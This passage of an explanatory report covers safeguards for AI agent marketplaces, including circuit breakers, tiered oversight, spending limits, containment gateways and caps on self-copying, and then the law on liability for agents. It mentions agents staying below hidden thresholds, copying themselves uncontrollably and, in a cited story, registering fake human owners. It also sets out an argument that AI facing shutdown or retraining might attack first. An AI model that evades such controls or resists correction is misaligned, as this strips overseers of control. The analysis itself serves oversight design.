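Reversing a purchase is sometimes easier than deciding who was at fault, and card companies already do this for people. Chan and colleagues warn of moral hazard, because owners who can undo any purchase have less reason to supervise their agents. Making owners pay part of the cost of each reversal, like the excess on an insurance policy, would give them back some of that reason. Reversing a purchase can't undo the harm if the agent has sent confidential information to a stranger.

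### Market rules

A marketplace operator can see patterns that no single buyer sees, such as a sudden rise in the number of trades. A *circuit breaker* halts or slows trading automatically when such a figure passes a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version that begins with mild measures, such as higher fees or slower service for the agents involved, and ends with a pause of all non-essential activity. They want operators to keep the triggers hidden and change them, because agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold. The disadvantage is that an honest trader can't know in advance what will halt its business.

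One exchange paused its trading during the flash crash. No operator can pause the whole web, but Chan and colleagues suggest that each service could have a separate entrance for agents. If a malicious message started spreading from agent to agent, the service could close that entrance while people kept using the site. Agents that can already use the pages made for people would need a reason to use the agent entrance, such as faster service.

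*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight: AI overseers flag suspicious activity, automated systems temporarily freeze accounts and collect evidence, and human experts still decide the hardest cases. The number of experts needed depends mainly on how many cases reach them. A market with 18 million payments a month, roughly what Bitquery counted in August 2026, would need about three full-time reviewers if one payment in 10,000 reached a person and each review took 15 minutes. It would need about 280 if one payment in 100 did.

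A small fee per message would discourage both needless enquiries to landlords and spam. If each message cost one cent, a flat-hunter's agent that wrote to 200 landlords would pay $2, while a spammer's agent that sent a million messages would pay $10,000. But the same fee would add a third to the price of a summary sold for three cents, so an operator would have to set different fees for different kinds of trade.

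Auctions with equal budgets address the advantage of people who can pay more. Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone starts with the same amount of a virtual currency, which agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. By Dworkin's standard, the result is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

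For example, Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and both want the last evening slot on a shared computer. Ana's agent wins with a bid of 60, and Ben's stops at 40. If those bids reflect what the slot is worth to each of them, Ana prefers the slot to 60 credits and Ben prefers the credits, so neither envies the other. But if the slot was worth 80 credits to Ben and his agent bid too low, he envies her. Equal budgets don't make up for differences in how well agents bid, and people without an agent get nothing.

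A *mission economy* goes further and pays agents for progress towards a public goal. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small trials first, such as managing a university's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply. It also reports criticisms from Kirchherr and colleagues that mission-oriented policy can simplify contested goals, rely too much on top-down direction, consult too narrow a group, favour chosen industries and have unintended effects. An agent economy could make the unintended effects worse. For example, if a city paid delivery agents to use less fuel, the easiest way to earn the money might be to stop serving distant suburbs.

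### Barriers and a separate currency

Some failures will get past a market's own rules, so a barrier around the market is meant to contain them. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents reach the outside world only through monitored gateways, with people checking consequential outputs before they take effect. They accept that the volume of outputs could overwhelm those people. They also describe a "leakage problem", in which every channel that makes the market useful is also a way for harm to get out.

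A separate agent currency could slow the flow of money out of a market without a check on every output. For example, agents could trade in credits, with a single exchange converting at most $10,000 worth into dollars each day. If a faulty model made agents try to sell $1 million of credits in an hour, only $10,000 would leave the market that day, giving people time to find the fault. But honest owners would also need 100 days to withdraw their $1 million, and the limit wouldn't protect them if the credits lost value.

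Several small currencies, each for one community or purpose, could further limit how far a crash spreads. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early studies of local currencies that people already use, which found that these currencies strengthened social ties but faced obstacles to adoption. An agent currency would also face a large obstacle, because agents can already pay almost anyone in digital dollars and would lose that convenience by switching.

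### Limits on copying

Every copy of an agent needs a computer to run on, and the obstacles to renting one are mostly accidental. In *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025), a fictional entrepreneur renting servers and registering a web address has to fill in forms, enter card details and type a code sent to his phone, all steps designed for people. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who work for a payments start-up, want to remove such obstacles so that agents can trade freely, but this would also make it easier for agents to multiply.

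Tomašev and colleagues propose that the market could quarantine an agent that creates new agents unusually fast, and ration its computing power. In an emergency, operators could disable the tools that agents use to modify themselves. A crude quota on new agents would also restrict honest firms, because a shop that starts 1,000 extra agents for a holiday sale looks much like an agent that is copying itself out of control.

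Even partial limits can stop growth. If hosting companies refuse to host a quarter of all copies, the average falls from 1.2 copies per agent to 0.9, below the growth threshold. But a rejected agent can try another company. If three companies each refuse a quarter of requests and decide independently, an agent that tries all three fails less than 2% of the time, so the average only falls to about 1.18.

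### An agent with $500

Suppose an owner gives an agent $500 for a month of market research. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent buys a $2 report, fails to save it and buys it again 30 seconds later. It keeps doing this, spending $4 a minute. The table shows what would happen with each control on its own.

| Control | When the agent stops | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| None, with automatic top-ups | 5 p.m., when the owner looks | $1,920 |
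| $500 in total | 11:05 a.m. | $500 |
| $50 a day | 9:12 a.m. | $50 on the first day |
| $20 per seller | 9:05 a.m. | $20 |
| Pause at a third identical purchase | 9:01 a.m. | $4 |

The cheapest fix is a circuit breaker that the firm runs for its own agents. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports that Forcepoint recommends circuit breakers, along with separate budgets for each user and team. Forcepoint sells security products, but its diagnosis is plausible: security staff rarely look at the bills, and finance staff rarely look at how the agents work. Escrow wouldn't help, because the seller delivered the report every time. A verified identity wouldn't stop the agent, though it would let a puzzled seller contact the owner.

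A subtler mistake would get past most of these controls. Suppose the agent buys 25 different $2 reports a day from 25 sellers, all about the wrong product. It never repeats a purchase or exceeds the limit for a seller, so only the daily limit slows its spending. An owner who reads the reports every evening loses $50, and one who reads them once a week loses $350. The owner can therefore set the daily limit by dividing the loss she can accept by the number of days between her checks.

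Agent currencies and limits on copying wouldn't have saved this owner a cent, because they protect other people from her agent.

### Trade moves to the laxest venue

That difference affects which controls will spread. Suppose a strict marketplace charges 4% more than a lax one to pay for identity checks and dispute handling. If buyers lose 8% of their money to fraud in the lax marketplace and 1% in the strict one, they do better paying the higher fee. But no buyer gains by paying extra for a circuit breaker that protects strangers' savings. This may be why companies already sell spending limits while limits on copying remain a proposal.

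Agents could make the problem worse by moving faster than people. In The Paypers' *Are AI Agents the New Ecommerce Gatekeepers?*, Wolf Ruzicka of the payments company Unlimit discusses agents that choose a payment method by cost, speed or rewards, which he expects to benefit users. But an agent told to minimise cost could also move its owner's business to the venue with the fewest checks, even if the owner never decided to avoid them. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger for agents themselves, because those that run careful safety checks cost more and respond more slowly. They suggest certificates that let safer agents charge higher prices, but this would require certifiers to be more honest than TRUSTe was.

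An agent needs a model, a computer and usually a way to pay. If every hosting company refused to run unidentified agents, lax payment companies would matter much less, but if a few still accepted them, the agents would move to those companies. Some owners don't need any provider's consent, because they can run a published model on their own computer and pay from a blockchain wallet. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor such an agent, and suggest collecting reports from the people and agents that deal with it.

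People and businesses can also refuse to trade with unidentified agents. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab block unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility of making it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. Either measure makes a market with lax rules less attractive, because money earned there is harder to spend elsewhere. Neither works well if one country lets these agents trade freely, so Tomašev and colleagues also want international agreement on basic safety standards.

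### The power of the gatekeepers

Companies that can jointly shut out a dangerous agent can also shut out a competitor. The banks' block protects customers from theft, but it could stop them from using an independent agent that moves their savings to the highest interest rate. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if powerful people, or agents themselves, took over the central infrastructure, they could switch off its safeguards or use them to cause harm.

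Large companies are already writing the rules for AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the FIDO Alliance's group on identifying agents, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group on payments. These firms know the systems well, but they also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

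Governments could provide some of the infrastructure instead. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and the WE BUILD project see the European Union's digital identity wallets as a basis for trust in agents. Using these wallets would make owners less dependent on card networks but more dependent on the state. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes identifiers that owners control and can move between platforms, so that an agent wouldn't lose its record if its owner fell out with one company.

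Sharing a standard for recognising agents is safer than sharing every decision about which ones to reject. Under the Know-Your-Agent framework, card networks and digital wallets would recognise agents in a common way but keep their own risk controls. A seller that Visa wrongly rejected might then still be able to trade through Ant, but so might a fraudster. That risk is acceptable for small frauds, because escrow and refunds can partly repair the harm. Joint bans make more sense against agents that break into computers or copy themselves without limit, because a single provider willing to serve them could keep them running.

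Whether a ban needs human review should also depend on its length. An automated system can reasonably impose a one-hour freeze, because a mistaken one would cost most sellers little. A permanent ban from every payment network could end a business, so a person should hear the owner's side before it takes effect.

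## Who answers in law for an agent that nobody supervises?

The person or firm that uses an agent is usually legally responsible for it, because the law treats the agent as a tool. This rule settles most questions about contracts. It is less helpful to an outsider whom the agent harms, and it doesn't cover an agent that no longer has a user.

Suppose a landscaping firm uses an agent to prepare its digging jobs. The agent pays another firm's agent $2 for a map of underground pipes, and nobody at either firm looks at the sale. The map leaves out a water main. The landscaping firm's digger cuts the pipe and floods a neighbour's cellar, which costs her $12,000.

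### Is the sale a contract?

In the United States, the landscaping firm and the data seller almost certainly have a contract. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, covers such sales. West Virginia's version, *Automated transaction*, lets the parties' software form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule.

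A contract normally requires both sides to intend to make one. The Act's drafters found that intention in the way each party programs and uses its machine, so the landscaping firm can't avoid the contract by showing that nobody there wanted this particular map. The drafters were mostly thinking of simple programs, such as one that orders parts for a car factory. But they also foresaw software that would learn and rewrite its own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt.

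Other countries have a newer template in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and the UN General Assembly has only recommended that countries consider doing so.

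A valid contract can still be bad for the firm. The seller's terms may limit any refund to the price of the map, and the firm can't avoid that limit just because only its agent read the terms. Whether the limit holds depends on ordinary contract law, which usually protects businesses less than consumers.

### Whom does the contract bind?

The contract binds the two firms, not their agents. The word "agent" is confusing here because in law it normally means someone, such as an estate agent, who agrees to act for another person and owes them duties. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law. DeMott regards agentic AI as an instrument that its developer creates and its user deploys, not as the legal agent of either. If courts agree, firms will find it harder to argue that their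 software exceeded its authority, because a tool has no legal authority.

The Model Law reaches a similar result. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to decide whose act something was. Otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if that person doesn't know about the individual steps. UNCITRAL suggests that courts consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that merely provides the system as a service doesn't become the buyer, though the user may have a claim against the company if the system was badly designed.

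Mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the landscaper's agent misreads a decimal point and pays $2,000 for the $2 map. Under article 7, the payment is still the firm's act, even if it was unexpected. Article 8, an optional rule, would stop the seller from relying on the payment if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it. A seller who always charges $2 should have noticed the mistake. But if only software handled the sale, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind from the system's design and use, but left the question to judges.

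In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. After a fault on Quoine's trading platform, B2C2's program sold a cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer had known and found that he had not written the program with such a mistake in mind. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model may choose a price that no programmer ever considered.

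Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine can sometimes cancel the deal if the machine gave no chance to correct it. This rule would not help the landscaper, because mistakes by the machine itself mostly fall under the ordinary law of mistake. Even a person can't use the rule after benefiting from the purchase, and access to information can count as a benefit.

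Firms could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known American ruling on shopping agents concerns hacking law, not whether the agents' purchases are valid. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

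On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The court also worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

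The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They might decide differently about an agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers, as many agents do. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to run agents on their customers' devices, where the customer is more likely to be legally responsible for what the agent does.

Websites can still enforce their terms of service. Ropes & Gray point to an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles. hiQ won an important ruling under the same hacking law but later accepted a $500,000 judgment after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A shop that bans agents in its terms could bring a similar claim, possibly against the customer.

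### Who pays for the flooded cellar?

The neighbour never agreed to anything, so the contract for the map doesn't limit her claim. She can consider four defendants.

| Defendant | Basis for a claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Landscaping firm | It dug without checking properly | Few, if it has money or insurance |
| Data seller | It sold a map with a missing pipe | She has to find the seller and show that it owed her a duty |
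| Agent's developer | The software was unsafe | She has to show that the agent was at fault as well as the map |
| Marketplace | It listed the seller | It often isn't liable unless it posed as the seller or ignored warnings |

The landscaping firm is the easiest party to hold liable. American states generally require anyone who digs to notify a service that has utility companies mark their pipes. If the firm relied on a $2 map instead, it broke an ordinary safety rule, and using an agent does not excuse it. Article 10 of the Model Law states the same principle for automated contracting. A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It made the airline compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about a fare.

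Here the landscaping firm is both the principal and the operator. If it had hired another company to run the agent, the neighbour could also sue that company for setting it up carelessly.

The data seller's liability depends partly on whether a map counts as a product. American courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, so a publisher can be liable for a dangerous error even if it was careful. But in 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a mushroom guide that way, although two readers who relied on it needed liver transplants. A pipe map is more like a chart, since people use it as a technical tool. In the EU the seller has a better defence, because the revised Product Liability Directive does not treat mere information as a product.

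The same directive makes it easier to sue the developer. Member states have to bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It covers software, including AI, and holds manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The neighbour would still need to show that a defect was likely. Her case would be stronger if the agent was sold for planning excavations than if it was a general shopping agent that somebody used for that purpose.

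The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, so it would cover damage to her cellar but not to a shop's storeroom. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are the most likely kind when agents trade data, bookings or advertising. If the faulty map had only made another company lose a building contract, that company would have to rely on national negligence rules, which often give strangers little protection against financial loss.

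After paying the neighbour, the landscaping firm can try to recover the $12,000 from the others. The seller's terms may limit the firm's claim against it to $2. The developer's terms may be no better, since Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a large AI provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under the EU directive, such terms can't block the neighbour's claim against the developer, but they may leave a small firm with the whole bill if she sues only the firm.

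Two US senators want developers to bear more of the responsibility, at least for hacking. In October 2026 Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make both developers and the businesses that run agents liable, even criminally, if the agents break into computers. The bill is not yet law, and as the law firm Dickinson Wright describes it, it would not cover harm from a bad map.

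### Does anyone have to watch?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but most trading agents don't fall into that category. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, avoid trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. Users must assign the oversight to someone competent.

Article 14 requires a person to oversee the system ("on the loop", in the terms used for web agents) but does not generally require anyone to approve each decision ("in the loop"). A system that acts faster than its overseer can follow would be hard to reconcile with this duty, even if it had a stop button.

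The high-risk list covers uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. An agent that hires freelancers could therefore fall under article 14. One that buys pipe maps, haggles over bicycles or sets the price of bottled water normally wouldn't. The list also includes safety components of the water supply, but an agent that plans digging near a water main isn't one.

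The duty does not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Official guidance written specifically for agents covers more of them but has less legal force. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit what their agents can reach, name the people responsible, and decide in advance which actions, such as irreversible ones, need human approval. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, including work on security and on how agents identify themselves. NIST can't fine companies that ignore its standards.

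Voluntary standards can still matter after an accident. A judge deciding whether the landscaping firm was careless may ask what a sensible firm would have done, and a government framework is useful evidence of that. Insurers and large customers can also make compliance a condition of doing business.

### When there is no owner

All these rules assume that a person or company can be held responsible for the agent. Suppose the data seller was an agent whose owner had died, and it kept selling maps because it still had money in its wallet to pay for its server. The neighbour could still sue the landscaping firm, but the firm would have nobody to recover its money from. If the ownerless agent had harmed the neighbour directly, she might have nobody to sue.

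A register could require every agent to have a named owner. Hu and Fangting tested this idea by inventing attacks on their fictional standard, which also requires a human heir. When an owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property. In their story, criminals take a living owner's agents by bribing witnesses to declare her dead. The checks become stricter, but an agent then hires people to pass identity tests for it and registers a fake human as its owner, so it appears in the register as complying with every rule.

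Land and company registers also contain sham owners, but they are still useful because most people don't cheat. A register of agents would probably help in the ordinary case of a forgotten agent whose owner left honest heirs. It would do much less against someone who wanted the agent to be untraceable.

Hu and Fangting's comparison with feral animals suggests other remedies. The law could punish people who abandon agents, as it punishes those who abandon pets, or let whoever captures an agent become its owner. Eradicating an agent is harder, because there may be no one who can switch it off. But the companies that issue digital dollars can freeze its money, and other services can refuse to deal with it.

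Compulsory insurance would compensate victims even if nobody could find the owner. It would also reduce the incentive to be careless. Suppose one map in 100,000 causes a $12,000 flood, so the average harm is 12 cents per map, and a 5-cent check against official records would prevent it. An agent with only $500 can't lose more than that, so skipping the check costs it an average of half a cent per map, which is less than the check costs. An insurer would have to charge at least 12 cents for each unchecked map but could charge almost nothing for a checked one, so making the check would save the agent money. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the agent makes the check.

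Somebody also has to refuse service to uninsured agents, and hosting companies are the obvious candidates. If the law made them pay for harm done by uninsured agents, they would ask for proof of insurance before renting out a server. Making them liable for everything an agent does would be harsher, because a host can't judge the quality of every map its customers sell. Hosts might respond by refusing agents from small firms. Requiring them to act only after a warning would avoid that, but it would come too late for the first victim. None of these rules would cover an agent that runs on somebody's own computer.

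### Should an agent be a legal person?

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Qu and colleagues consider giving self-funding agents a limited version of this status, which would not include human rights. Victims could sue the agent, courts could fine it or seize its funds, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond.

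If agents were legal persons, people could use them to avoid paying for harm. The data seller could put $10 in an agent's wallet, collect the profits every evening and tell the neighbour to sue the agent. Qu and colleagues therefore want people who materially help to deploy an agent, or who benefit from its deployment, to remain liable too, especially if the agent lacks required safeguards. If they do remain liable, personhood adds little when the agent has a solvent owner. It mainly helps by giving courts a defendant when there is no solvent owner, but suing the agent achieves nothing if its wallet is empty.

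In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting future AI systems that have their own goals and could do serious harm make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They argue that if people can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, it has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to move against it before it does. With these rights, they argue, both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict.

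Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does. If trade raises the value of peace to 6, neither side gains by attacking first. Rights alone don't guarantee peace, though, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. The gain from trade could also shrink if the AI came to need less from people, and property rights would meanwhile have let it grow rich. The argument does not apply to a present-day agent that sells maps, because it poses no such threat.

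Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws prevent an owner from blaming an agent as if it were a separate person, but they don't make anyone else pay when the owner has disappeared.

Bans on AI personhood may be easier to get around than they look. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how somebody could set up a limited liability company, commit it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it without any human members. Many states dissolve a company that stays without members for long, and courts might reject the arrangement anyway. But if it worked, a ban wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because the company would be the legal person.
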